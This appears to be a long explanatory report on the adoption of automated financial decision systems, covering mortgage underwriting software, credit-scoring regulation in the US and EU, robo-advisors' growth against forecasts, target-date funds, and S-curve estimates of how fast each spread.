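The software also let some people borrow more. In the mid-1990s, Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers whose debt payments came to as much as 72% of their income, twice the usual manual limit. In 1996, Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn of Freddie Mac described a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,000 house. The mortgage would take nearly 45% of her income, and she was approved in three days.

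Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the effect by comparing early users of the two systems. Both groups automated at about the same time, but only Loan Prospector brought new lending rules, so a difference between the groups should come from the rules and not from automation as such. The main worry is that more adventurous lenders might have picked Loan Prospector. The lenders' sales in earlier years suggest otherwise, since those that chose it were mainly those that already sold to Freddie Mac. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

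high(i) = a + g + β × new rules + error

Here high(i) is 1 if loan i was more than 2.5 times the borrower's income and 0 otherwise. The "new rules" term is 1 for loans that Loan Prospector's early users made from 1994 onwards. The term a accounts for lasting differences between lenders, and g accounts for anything that affected buyers with similar incomes in the same ZIP code and year.

Across 675,000 loans from 1992 to 1996, the new rules raised the share of these large loans by 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of 22%. The increase was similar for richer and poorer borrowers. The share barely changed among loans that still had to meet other requirements, such as those sold to Fannie Mae or insured by the government, which makes it more likely that the software's rules caused the rise.

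The software saved little time. Lenders using Loan Prospector closed loans 3.6 days sooner than similar lenders that had adopted neither system, and those using Desktop Underwriter closed them 3.0 days sooner. Refusals came 11 and 6 days sooner, respectively. Assessing the borrower is only one step in a house purchase, and the software didn't speed up the others.

Buyers who can borrow more can bid more for houses. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan looked at 6,426 ZIP codes and found that where Loan Prospector's early users had a market share 4.4 percentage points larger, house prices had risen an extra 1.8% by 1996. Prices there had not been growing faster before. Similar lenders that hadn't adopted a system had no such effect.

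Foote and colleagues agree that software loosened income limits in the 1990s, but they had found no large effect on house prices, partly because owners could sell homes they had been renting out when more people wanted to buy. They also reject the idea that looser standards drove the boom of the 2000s. According to the Boston Fed's summary of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, the main evidence is that average mortgages grew at the same rate for high- and low-income borrowers during the boom, whereas easier income limits should have helped people on low incomes most.

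Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the software let people at every income level borrow more, so similar growth across income levels doesn't rule it out as a cause. They also argue that Foote and colleagues treated lenders as adopting the systems immediately, when most did so gradually up to 2000. Gradual adoption better fits the timing of the rise in national house prices.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have reduced their estimates. An early version of their study, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2024), put the increase in large loans at 18% and attributed over half of US house-price growth from 1993 to 2002 to the new systems. The 2026 revision puts the increase at about 10% and estimates that the systems raised prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005, when US house prices roughly doubled. Even the 16% depends on strong assumptions,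 because it extrapolates from small local differences in market share to systems that handled most of the country's mortgages, and it assumes that later adopters affected prices as the first ones did. The local effect is well supported, but the national effect could be much smaller than estimated.

When many lenders use one program, a change to its rules alters lending at all of them at once, much as portfolio insurers' formulas led them to make the same sales in 1987. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties where more lenders shared a system. The effect was modest, with a typical difference in sharing between pairs of counties corresponding to a difference of about one percentage point in price correlation.

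### When people overrule the software

Lenders call it a low-side override when a person approves an applicant the software rejected, and a high-side override when a person rejects one it approved. Few lenders publish how often either happens, but the denial rates that Bhutta and colleagues studied suggest that overrides are common in mortgage lending.

Overrides also take time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan examined 5.6 million mortgages from 2018 and 2019. Loans the software had approved closed about 3.6 days sooner than those no system had checked, while loans lenders made without its approval took about 6 days longer. The comparison is rough because harder cases would probably have been slower anyway.

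A car-loan lender helped to test whether people's judgement improves on the software's. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied 140,000 applications randomly assigned to a human underwriter or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If 100 of every 1,000 loans approved by people defaulted, about 93 of the algorithm's would.

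People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. According to the published version, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), human underwriters did worse than the software on riskier and more complicated loans, which lenders usually keep for people. The gap was also wider where an underwriter's interests were more likely to differ from the lender's. For instance, an underwriter might gain from approving more loans.

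Managers don't necessarily trust such results. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) reports that Carter and Hersh worked with a large bank in 2020 to predict how its loans would perform, and most managers who saw the algorithm's predictions did not change their beliefs. Khoei found that some US car lenders leave a large share of applications to software, while others still depend mainly on human decisions. Lenders may keep human underwriters as insurance, because a model trained on past data can fail when something new happens, such as the pandemic of 2020. The experiment by Jansen and colleagues can't rule this out, because average performance on ordinary loans is weak evidence of performance in a sudden crisis.

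### The 2008 crisis and the ability to repay

The mortgage defaults that began around 2007 gave Congress and lenders good reason to take decisions back from software. Underwriting software can't make a good decision from a false income, and Zhao describes how brokers and lenders falsified borrowers' incomes, or worked with appraisers to inflate house values, so that loans would pass. Blackburn and Vermilyea estimated in 2012 that mortgage data overstated incomes by about 15% to 20% in 2005 and 2006.

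Economists disagree about how much the software was to blame for the defaults. The Boston Fed's summary of the study by Foote and colleagues attributes them to borrowers and lenders who expected house prices to keep rising. But a human underwriter applying the old 36% limit would have turned down many buyers whose loans made sense only if prices went up, and a program that gives little weight to income removes that check.

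Lenders tightened their standards after the crisis, and the market for the riskiest mortgages almost vanished, as *Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance* recounts. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also made lenders buy back more loans that broke their rules, so lenders checked files more carefully. Refinancing a mortgage took longer than in 2005 but was still about ten business days quicker than before 1995.

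Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Since January 2014 its rules have required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay, based on verified income and debts. This requirement addressed false inputs more than the software itself. Lenders got strong legal protection for "qualified mortgages", for which the borrower's debt payments generally could not exceed 43% of income. But the CFPB made a temporary exception for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac were eligible to buy, whatever the ratio. A lender could show that a loan was eligible by running it through Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector, so the reform gave the software's approval some legal weight. The exception lasted until October 2022, when a test based mainly on the loan's price fully replaced the 43% limit.

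The crisis changed what lenders fed into the software and how strict it was, but lenders kept using it. A decade later, most standard mortgage applications still went through it.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer, complained on Twitter that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Goldman Sachs issued the card and used software to set the limits. Customer service staff couldn't explain the difference, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

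New York's Department of Financial Services reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Goldman Sachs assessed each person separately, and married people who share their money can still have very different credit histories. A wife who has only used a card on her husband's account, for example, may have little history of her own. The department also criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of openness.

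Goldman Sachs kept its algorithm. The inquiry suggests that people will object to a lawful decision if they can't get anyone to explain it, which is a practical reason for lenders to keep staff who can review decisions. The inquiry doesn't settle whether it is fair to judge spouses by separate credit histories, because the department was only enforcing existing law.

### The SCHUFA ruling and the EU's AI Act

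EU data-protection law, in force since 2018, starts from a stricter position than American law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the customer can usually contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

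For years credit bureaus assumed that this right didn't affect them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. A German woman challenged that view after a lender turned her down based on a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at who decides in practice, so an employee who always follows the score doesn't make the decision a human one.

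In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. Britain has loosened its rules since leaving the EU. A 2025 law allows companies to make most decisions by software alone, as long as customers can challenge them and ask for human review.

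The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the software itself. It classes AI that judges people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. That person must be able to disregard or reverse its output and be aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Lenders must tell customers that they are using such a system and must assess its effect on people's rights before using it. The rules cover loans to individuals but not to companies, and lawyers still argue over whether the simplest scorecards count as AI.

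These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. It is too early to tell whether they will slow automated lending. They are unlikely to end it, because the Act requires that someone be able to overrule the software but does not require a person to approve each loan.

### Loans that no employee sees

There is no official figure for the share of consumer loans that software approves alone. Card issuers usually decide on ordinary applications within a minute or so, which leaves no time for a person to read them, but they seldom publish the share that software decides. The best-known figure comes from Upstart, a US company whose software assesses applicants for banks and credit unions, mostly for personal loans. Upstart counts a loan as fully automated if none of its staff were involved from the first request to the payment of the money. About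 70% of the loans made through Upstart were fully automated in 2020, and about 90% were by 2024.

Upstart's business suits automation unusually well. Most of its loans are for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and there is no house to value. Its figure is also a share of completed loans, so it leaves out applicants who were refused or gave up.

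## Did robo-advisors grow as fast as forecasters expected?

A customer agrees once to use a robo-advisor, and the software then runs her investments, which is a larger job than paying a household's monthly bills. In 2015 and 2016, forecasters expected robo-advisors to hold between $255 billion and $8 trillion by 2020. The services held a few hundred billion dollars, so the lower forecasts were fairly close and the higher ones were far off. Which of the lower forecasts was closest depends on whether the total includes services that let customers phone a human adviser.

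### What the software does after the customer agrees

A new customer fills in a questionnaire about her age, her income, when she will need the money and what she would do if her savings fell by a fifth. The software turns the answers into a risk level and matches it to a mix of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and mostly follow an index.

Many services choose the mix by looking for the highest expected return at a given level of risk. In the simplest case, with shares and one safe asset, the rule is:

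share of money in stocks = m / (A × s²)

Here m is the extra yearly return the firm expects from stocks, s is how much that return typically varies, and A is the customer's dislike of risk, estimated from the questionnaire. If m is 5% and s is 16%, a customer with A = 3 gets about 65% in stocks, and one with A = 6 gets about 33%. The firm's staff supply m and s and choose the funds, so people still make many of the most important decisions.

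After that, the software keeps the mix steady. Suppose the customer invests $10,000, with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and stocks rise by 20% while bonds don't change in value. Stocks are now worth $7,200 out of $11,200, or 64%. The software sells $480 of them and buys bonds to bring the share back to 60%.

In taxable US accounts, many services also sell investments that have lost value, to cut the customer's tax. If a fund she bought for $10,000 falls to $8,000, the software can sell it and immediately buy a similar one. She stays invested and can deduct the $2,000 loss from other gains or, up to $3,000 a year, from her wages. Deducting it from wages taxed at 22% saves her $440. Some of that tax is only postponed. If the replacement fund, which cost her $8,000, rises to $10,000 and she sells it, she owes $300 on the $2,000 gain at a 15% rate.

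The customer doesn't approve any of these trades and usually sees them only afterwards. She can change her risk level or withdraw her money at any time. US robo-advisors must register with the SEC, as human advisers do, according to the CFA Institute.

### Start-ups first, then Schwab and Vanguard

Betterment, a New York start-up, opened to the public in 2010. Its main rival, Wealthfront, began in 2008 as KaChing, a site for copying professional investors, and changed its name when it switched to automated investing in 2011, according to Access IPOs' *Wealthfront IPO*. Both came to charge about 0.25% of a customer's assets a year, when traditional advisers typically charged around 1%.

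The big firms entered the market in 2015 and overtook the startups almost at once. The broker Charles Schwab launched Intelligent Portfolios, which drew 33,000 accounts and $2.4 billion in less than three months. Wealthfront had needed about three and a half years to gather that many accounts and Betterment more than four, according to estimates in a Silver Lane Advisors white paper summarised in ThinkAdvisor's *5 Predictions About the Future of Robo-Advisors*.

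The fund company Vanguard cut the minimum for its advice service from $500,000 to $50,000 and the fee from 0.70% to 0.30%. The service, which combines software with human advisers, soon held $21 billion. But KPMG's *Robo advising* (2016) cites a trade-press report that almost half of that total was money Vanguard had moved from an older, more expensive service. Those customers had already given someone authority over their savings, so moving their money raised the robo-advice figures without showing much new willingness to delegate.

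### Four forecasts for 2020

The best-known of the four forecasts came from two consultancies, Cerulli and A.T. Kearney. The other two came from MyPrivateBanking, a research firm, and BI Intelligence, Business Insider's research arm. Steves noted in *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?* that the numbers differed wildly. Cerulli's forecast appears in InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015), and BI Intelligence's appears in Business Insider's *THE ROBO-ADVISING REPORT*.

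| Forecaster | Assets expected by 2020 | Where | Growth behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyPrivateBanking | $255 billion | Worldwide | From just over $50 billion, or about 39% a year |
| Cerulli | $489 billion | US | From $18.7 billion, or about 92% a year |
| A.T. Kearney | $2.2 trillion | US | 68% a year |
| BI Intelligence | About $8 trillion | Worldwide | Robo-advisors reach about 10% of all managed assets |

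Cerulli expected faster growth than A.T. Kearney but a much smaller total, because the two started from very different estimates of the market's size at the time. A.T. Kearney's forecast of $2.2 trillion in 2020, at 68% growth a year, implies about $165 billion in 2015. The research firm Aite, which KPMG also cites, expected only $55 billion to $60 billion by the end of that year. Had A.T. Kearney applied its growth rate to Aite's figure, it would have predicted about $770 billion for 2020. So most of the gap between its forecast and the outcome probably came from its starting estimate, either because it counted more kinds of service or because it overestimated how many people were already using them.

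Cerulli's starting figure, by contrast, was too low. Cerulli said its definition covered Schwab and Vanguard as well as the start-ups, and that a robo-advisor could include human help. Yet Vanguard's service alone held more than $18.7 billion in 2015. Cerulli's forecast came close to some later counts partly because a very high growth rate made up for the low starting figure.

### What the services actually held

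Estimates of robo-advisors' assets around 2020 differ almost threefold. In February 2020, The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020) put the assets of American robo-advisors at just over a tenth of A.T. Kearney's $2.2 trillion forecast, or more than $220 billion. That summer, Walsh's *Robos Look Beyond Investing* (2020) gave "at least $440 billion", using data from the research firm Backend Benchmarking. InvestmentNews' *10 top-performing robo-advisers* gave the same firm's estimate for the end of 2019 as about $631 billion.

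The main reason for the spread is probably Vanguard. InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM* (2021) lists the biggest services at the end of 2020:

| Service | Assets, end of 2020 | Human advisers? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Personal Advisor Services | $212 billion | Yes, for all customers |
| Schwab | $57.9 billion | In the paid version |
| Betterment | $18.1 billion | In the dearer plan |
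| Personal Capital | $16.5 billion | Yes |
| Wealthfront | $15.85 billion | No |

The five add up to about $320 billion. Without Vanguard and Personal Capital, the total is $92 billion, and some of those customers could still talk to a planner. If services with human advisers count, Cerulli's forecast of $489 billion looks good and MyPrivateBanking's $255 billion is too low. If they don't count, even MyPrivateBanking's forecast was probably too high. A.T. Kearney's forecast was wrong under either definition, and BI Intelligence's could have been right only if customers outside the US had more than $7 trillion in robo-advisors.

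The later totals show little growth relative to the market. Morningstar, which rates investment funds, put robo-advisors' assets at about $740 billion in early 2022 in its *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2023). That was about 2.4% of a US retail investment market of $31.4 trillion. For 2024, Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (2025) gives $634 billion to $754 billion, based on Cerulli's data. The retail market was then $36.8 trillion, according to Morningstar's *Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), so the share was about 2%. A.T. Kearney had expected robo-advisors to reach 5.6% of Americans' investments by 2020.

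Condor Capital, a wealth manager that now publishes Backend Benchmarking's quarterly survey, gives a higher total of over $1 trillion, according to The Wealth Advisor. That total includes services with human advisers and firms that use software to manage workplace pension accounts.

Regulatory filings are the firmest evidence, but they give clear robo-advisor totals for only two of the big firms. *Robo-Advisor AUM by Provider* (2026) compares what US firms reported to the SEC. Betterment had $69.5 billion in 1.34 million accounts in February 2026, and Wealthfront's advisory arm reported $47.7 billion in about 687,000 accounts in a filing that May. Together, the two start-ups that began the industry held about $117 billion, less than half of what MyPrivateBanking had expected the whole industry to hold in 2020. Vanguard's advisory company reported $344.6 billion, but that figure combines its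 automated service with its human advice. Schwab's filings contain no separate figure for its robo-advisor.

Wealthfront's own headline figure also overstates how much its customers have invested. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2025), the prospectus for its first public share sale, gives $88.2 billion of "platform assets" in July 2025. Only 47% of that was in investment accounts, according to Renaissance Capital's *Digital financial advisory platform Wealthfront files for an estimated $250 million IPO* (2025), and the rest was in cash accounts that pay interest. A year later the total was $99 billion, of which $54.1 billion was invested, according to Sanders's *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The invested part had grown by 30% in a year, so the industry-wide levelling-off doesn't apply to every firm.

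### Small accounts earn small fees

A 0.25% fee on a $10,000 account brings in $25 a year. A firm that spends $300 on advertising to win that customer needs 12 years of fees to get the money back, before paying for anything else. Start-ups also had to advertise against brands people already knew. When KPMG surveyed 1,500 bank customers, about half had heard of Schwab's and Vanguard's services, but only about one in ten had heard of Wealthfront or Betterment.

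Wealthfront is an exception because it could spend less on winning clients. More than half of its new clients over two years came through referrals from existing ones, and it kept about 95% of its clients each year. Even so, it earned $61.8 million from cash accounts in the quarter to July 2026 and only $28.8 million from managing investments.

Other firms left the business. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought the start-up FutureAdvisor in 2015 for a reported $150 million to $200 million and later announced plans to sell FutureAdvisor's consumer business. Blooom, which managed workplace pension accounts, shut down suddenly, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Best Robo-Advisors* (2023). Goldman Sachs launched Marcus Invest in 2021 and agreed in 2024 to transfer its accounts to Betterment. JPMorgan also closed its service, and a spokesperson said the business had not grown large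 enough or become profitable for many firms. In *The Robo Report*, Jones, Goldstone and Schapiro (2024) took these exits, and a rise in Betterment's premium fee from 0.40% to 0.65%, as signs that firms struggle to profit from very cheap advice. All three work for Condor, which sells human advice, but the banks' decisions support their conclusion.

Large fund companies could accept low fees more easily. Schapiro, Condor's chief executive, said in Financial Advisor's *RIA Uncovers the Hidden Diversity Among Roboadvisors* that Vanguard or Schwab could run a robo-advisor at a loss because it brings in money that they profit from in other ways. This helps explain why forecasters were much better at predicting which firms would offer robo-advisors than how many people would use them. Cerulli expected nearly every firm that sells directly to investors to have one within three years. By 2022, most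 of the big ones offered one as a standard option, ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported.

Demand was harder to judge, partly because surveys ask people what they might do. More than 75% of the people KPMG surveyed said they were very or somewhat likely to consider a robo-advisor from their bank, but only 22% said "very likely". Signing up takes more effort than answering a survey, because it means choosing a firm, moving money and perhaps paying tax. Young people liked the idea most but had the least to invest.

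### Do people distrust software with their savings?

Matthias Memminger, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told The Globe and Mail that trusting an algorithm was a "leap of faith very few people are willing to make". Experiments provide good support for a version of this claim. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, who was sometimes themselves. Those who had seen the model work, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. Participants forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the model's.

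A robo-advisor will make visible mistakes, because any portfolio with stocks in it sometimes loses money. The result therefore suggests that customers would leave after a bad month or avoid the service in the first place. The same researchers later found a possible remedy: people were far more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Robo-advisors already offer similar control by letting customers change their risk level.

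Customers' behavior in a real crash fits the theory less well. US shares fell by about a third in February and March 2020, and more people opened accounts with robo-advisors, according to Backend Benchmarking. InvestmentNews' *Pandemic fuels rapid growth for robo-advisers* (2021) reports that Betterment's assets rose from $18 billion in 2020 to $29 billion, although some of that increase came from rising prices and its purchase of a rival's US accounts. The number of existing customers who left would be better evidence, because new customers hadn't yet seen the software lose their money.

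Many customers want a person to turn to. Cerulli warned in 2015 that automated advice would still need some human contact (Revesz, 2015, in *Cerulli*). Bank of America's version with human advisers has grown faster than its purely digital one, and its head of preferred banking told The Wealth Advisor that clients "almost always prefer to have someone to talk to". Fidelity merged its digital service into one with advisers in 2022. Banks also have their own reason to prefer this arrangement, since they can charge more for it. But Vanguard used it to build the largest service, at a fee close to what the start-ups charged, so customers' preference seems real.

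Customers who want a human adviser don't necessarily distrust software. A customer may phone an adviser for reassurance in a falling market, or for help with a pension or a divorce, and still be content for a program to place every trade.

### Who gained from automated advice

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied customers of a large Indian broker in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). The broker had introduced a tool that examined a customer's shares, worked out a better-balanced portfolio and listed the trades needed to reach it, which the customer could approve all at once. The tool had less authority than an American robo-advisor because it couldn't trade without the customer's approval.

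Customers who chose to use the tool had more money and traded more than those who didn't. To account for such differences, the researchers used the broker's phone campaign. They compared customers who answered the phone and went on to use the tool with customers who were called at the same time but didn't answer.

The gains went to people who had held only a few shares. They diversified more, their portfolios swung less and their returns improved. Customers who already held more than ten shares gained little from diversifying, and they traded more, so they paid more in fees without clearly earning more. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes, such as selling shares that had risen while keeping those that had fallen. The study covers one broker and investors who picked their own shares, so it may not apply to someone choosing between a robo-advisor and an index fund. That person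 would probably gain less, since an index fund is already diversified.

### The Schwab and Betterment penalties

Robo-advisors' most serious regulatory failures involved what firms told customers about the software. Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-advisor, Intelligent Portfolios, but kept from 6% to more than 29% of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers. In June 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis had shown the cash would leave customers worse off under most market conditions, and that Schwab hadn't told them so for more than three years.

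This cost could easily exceed the fee Schwab had waived. If a portfolio would otherwise earn 6% a year, holding 10% of it in cash at 0.5% costs the customer 0.55% a year, more than twice the 0.25% that rivals charged. KPMG had described Schwab's income from the cash in 2016, so an attentive reader of the trade press could have known about it. Few customers were likely to work out this cost themselves, because the service's appeal is that they don't have to examine the portfolio.

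Betterment's case concerned its tax feature. Between 2016 and 2019, it changed how often its software looked for losses to sell, from every day to every other day, without telling customers. Coding errors also stopped the software from selling some losses it should have. More than 25,000 accounts missed out on about $4 million in possible tax savings, or roughly $160 each. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty in April 2023, again without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Customers would have struggled to spot the error because the only sign was a trade that didn't happen.

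Customers did not obviously pull back after either penalty. Schwab's robo-advice assets rose from $57.9 billion at the end of 2020 to $81 billion at the end of 2023, though rising share prices probably account for a good part of the increase. Betterment's assets also kept growing.

### Target-date funds: the same idea by default

American workers have put far more money into target-date funds than into robo-advisors, which work in a similar way. Each target-date fund is for people who plan to retire around a given year. A fund for 2060 might hold about 90% of its money in stocks today and cut that to around half by 2060. Managers write the schedule in advance, and the fund follows it, rebalancing along the way. It is less personal than a robo-advisor, because everyone in the fund gets the same mix, and it requires even less input from the customer.

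These funds had existed since the 1990s without attracting much money. In 2006 the Pension Protection Act encouraged employers to enrol workers in pension plans automatically, unless they opted out. Employers then had to decide where to invest the money of workers who had made no choice. Many had used very safe funds, which grow slowly, for fear that workers would sue over losses. A Labor Department rule in October 2007 protected employers from that risk if they used one of a few approved types of investment, including target-date funds.

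The funds' share of the money in 401(k) plans, the main type of US workplace pension, rose from about 5% in 2006 to 38% in 2022, according to data that two industry research bodies collect from the plans. The share of plan members holding one rose from about 19% to 68% over the same years. Silver Lane's figures for 2015 fit this trend. They show that the funds held over $1 trillion, made up 20% of the money in workplace plans of this kind and received roughly 40% of new contributions.

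The growth continued despite an early and very public failure. Funds meant for people retiring in 2010 lost about a quarter of their value on average in 2008, leaving their holders almost no time to recover. Regulators held hearings, but employers kept choosing the funds as the default.

Inertia best explains the difference from robo-advisors. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. After the change, 86% of recent hires were in the plan, compared with 49% of employees at a similar stage before it. Workers could opt in before and opt out afterwards with little more than a form or a phone call, so most of the increase came from changing the default. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the company's choice of savings rate and fund, a money-market fund that few of them would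 have chosen themselves.

Target-date funds had other advantages too. Contributions come straight out of wages, employers often add money, and fund companies can win thousands of savers by persuading one employer, which avoids the advertising problem that caused many robo-advisors to fail. Comparing the two adoption shares therefore can't isolate the effect of the default. The Madrian and Shea study isolates it better, because the company and its pension plan stayed largely the same.

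A high adoption share under a default is therefore weak evidence of trust. Many people in target-date funds never decided that a preset schedule should run their savings, because their employers decided for them, and some don't know that it does. Automated advice has also done well through employers. In Condor's ranking for the end of 2023, Vanguard came first with $312 billion, and the next two firms, Edelman Financial Engines and Morningstar's retirement service, both sell mainly through workplace pension plans.

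## Why did some systems spread in five years and others in decades?

Target-date funds and robo-advisors do much the same job, but most US workplace savers now hold target-date funds, while robo-advisors have levelled off at about 2% of Americans' investments. These two are fairly easy to compare because both invest savings. Mortgage software, autopay and high-speed trading are harder to compare because their figures count loans, households and traded shares, respectively. A rough solution is to fit an S-curve to each system's adoption and compare how long each took to rise from 10% to 90% of its own ceiling.

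### Two fits worked through

Rearranging the logistic formula gives:

ln(share / (K - share)) = b(t - m)

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of the share reached so far to the share still to come. It rises by b each year, so anyone who assumes a ceiling K can calculate b from the shares at two dates. The share then takes 4.39/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

Desktop Underwriter handled 9% of the mortgages Fannie Mae bought in 1997 and 39% in 1999. If every mortgage might eventually have gone through the software, K is 100% and:

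- 1997: ln(9/91) = -2.31
- 1999: ln(39/61) = -0.45
- b = (-0.45 + 2.31) / 2 = 0.93
- time = 4.39 / 0.93 = 4.7 years

But usage levelled off near 60%. With a ceiling of 62%, the logarithms become ln(9/53) = -1.77 and ln(39/23) = 0.53, so b is 1.15 and the rise takes 3.8 years. Later figures fit the lower ceiling better. Fannie Mae reported that 59% of its 2001 purchases went through the software, which is what the 62% curve predicts, while the 100% curve predicts about 80%.

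For autopay, the survey figures are 21.8% of US households in 1995 and 53.4% in 2013. With a ceiling of 100%:

- 1995: ln(21.8/78.2) = -1.277
- 2013: ln(53.4/46.6) = 0.136
- b = (0.136 + 1.277) / 18 = 0.0785
- time = 4.39 / 0.0785 = 56 years

With a ceiling of 60%, the logarithms are -0.561 and 2.091, b is 0.147 and the rise takes 30 years. The two curves predict 70% and 58% of households in 2022, but the series ends in 2013, so no later figure is available to choose between them.

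### Six systems on one scale

The table gives each system two ceilings, a low one somewhat above the highest share in the row and a high one of 100%. For credit scoring, *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) used the Atlanta Fed's survey to date when each of 95 large US banks began scoring small-business loans. One bank started in 1992, two in 1993, six in 1994, nine in 1995, 28 in 1996 and nine more in the first half of 1997. Scoring was still spreading quickly then, so its low ceiling of 80% is a guess.

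| System | First use | Share at known dates | What it is a share of | Speed b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business credit scoring | 1992 | 9% (end of 1994), 58% (mid-1997) | Large US banks surveyed | 1.03–1.19 | 3.7 (ceiling 80%) to 4.3 (100%) |
| Mortgage software | 1995 | 9% (1997), 39% (1999) | Mortgages Fannie Mae bought that year | 0.93–1.15 | 3.8 (62%) to 4.7 (100%) |
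| High-frequency trading | By the early 2000s | 30% (2005), 61% (2009) | US share volume | 0.32–0.72 | 6 (65%) to 14 (100%) |
| Target-date funds | 1990s | 19% (2006), 68% (2022) | Members of 401(k) plans | 0.14–0.21 | 21 (75%) to 32 (100%) |
| Autopay | 1972 | 21.8% (1995), 53.4% (2013) | US households | 0.08–0.15 | 30 (60%) to 56 (100%) |
| Robo-advisors | 2010 | 2.4% (early 2022), about 2% (2024) | US retail investments | No fit | No fit |

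Autopay looks faster here than it would if we counted bills. Credit scoring has a similar problem, since a bank counts as an adopter once it scores any small-business loans, even if a loan officer makes every decision. Large banks took about four years to start using the scores, but in 2022 US banks still rarely let such software approve loans automatically. The fitted speeds therefore don't measure how quickly people handed over authority.

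Robo-advisors have no fitted curve because a logistic curve can only rise, and their share fell slightly between the two dates. It may have reached a ceiling of 2% or 3%, or it may be pausing far below a higher one. Fitting a curve also requires two dated shares above zero that measure the same thing, and several other systems lack them. British direct debit has a recent adoption figure but no earlier ones. The figures for Upstart's automated loans cover only one company, and computer trading on the currency venue EBS has only a starting date and a share for 2007.

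### How much the dates and sources matter

Both autopay curves run well below the survey results from 1998 to 2004, because growth was quick until 1998 and slow afterwards. For 2004 they give 36% and 41%, while the survey found 47.4%. By 2010 both are within about two points of the survey. With a 100% ceiling, the rise would last 19 years based on the 1995 and 1998 figures alone, but 93 years based on the 1998 and 2013 figures.

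The estimated rise time for high-frequency trading depends even more on which data are used. With a ceiling of 65%, TABB's estimates for 2005 and 2009 give a rise of six years. Replacing the 2009 estimate with TABB's figure of about 50% for 2012 gives 23 years, because the share had peaked in between and the curve doesn't allow for a fall. Replacing it with a 2009 estimate of 42% from Celent, another research firm, also gives 23 years. The Bundesbank (2016), Germany's central bank, quotes the 2012 figure and warns that the share is very difficult to measure.

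Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England said in 2011 that the share had risen from under a fifth in 2005 to between two-thirds and three-quarters, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on High Frequency Trading and Liquidity* (2011). Assuming 20% in 2005, 70% in 2011 and a ceiling of 75%, the rise takes about seven years, which brings the estimate back down. TABB's figures are also hard to check because the firm doesn't usually reveal its method, though it published a 500-word explanation of it in 2009, according to Global Custodian's *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*.

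These tests don't change which systems spread fastest and slowest. If autopay's ceiling were only 55%, barely above the last survey result, its rise would still take 20 years. The slowest reasonable estimate for mortgage software, which uses Freddie Mac's figures and a 100% ceiling, is seven years. High-frequency trading's place in the middle is much less certain.

### What the fast systems had in common

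Several explanations could account for the differences. The next table sets out the facts that bear on most of them.

| System | Who chose it | Who bore the losses | Could mistakes be undone? | How soon results showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business credit scoring | Banks | The bank | No, once it had lent the money | Months or years |
| Mortgage software | Lenders | Mostly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Sometimes, by making the lender buy the loan back | Years for a default, minutes for an approval |
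| High-frequency trading | Trading firms | The firm | Rarely | Seconds to a day |
| Target-date funds | Employers, for workers who made no choice | The saver | No | Decades |
| Autopay | Households | The customer at first, then usually the bank or biller | Usually, if the customer complained in time | A month |
| Robo-advisors | Households | The customer | No | Years |

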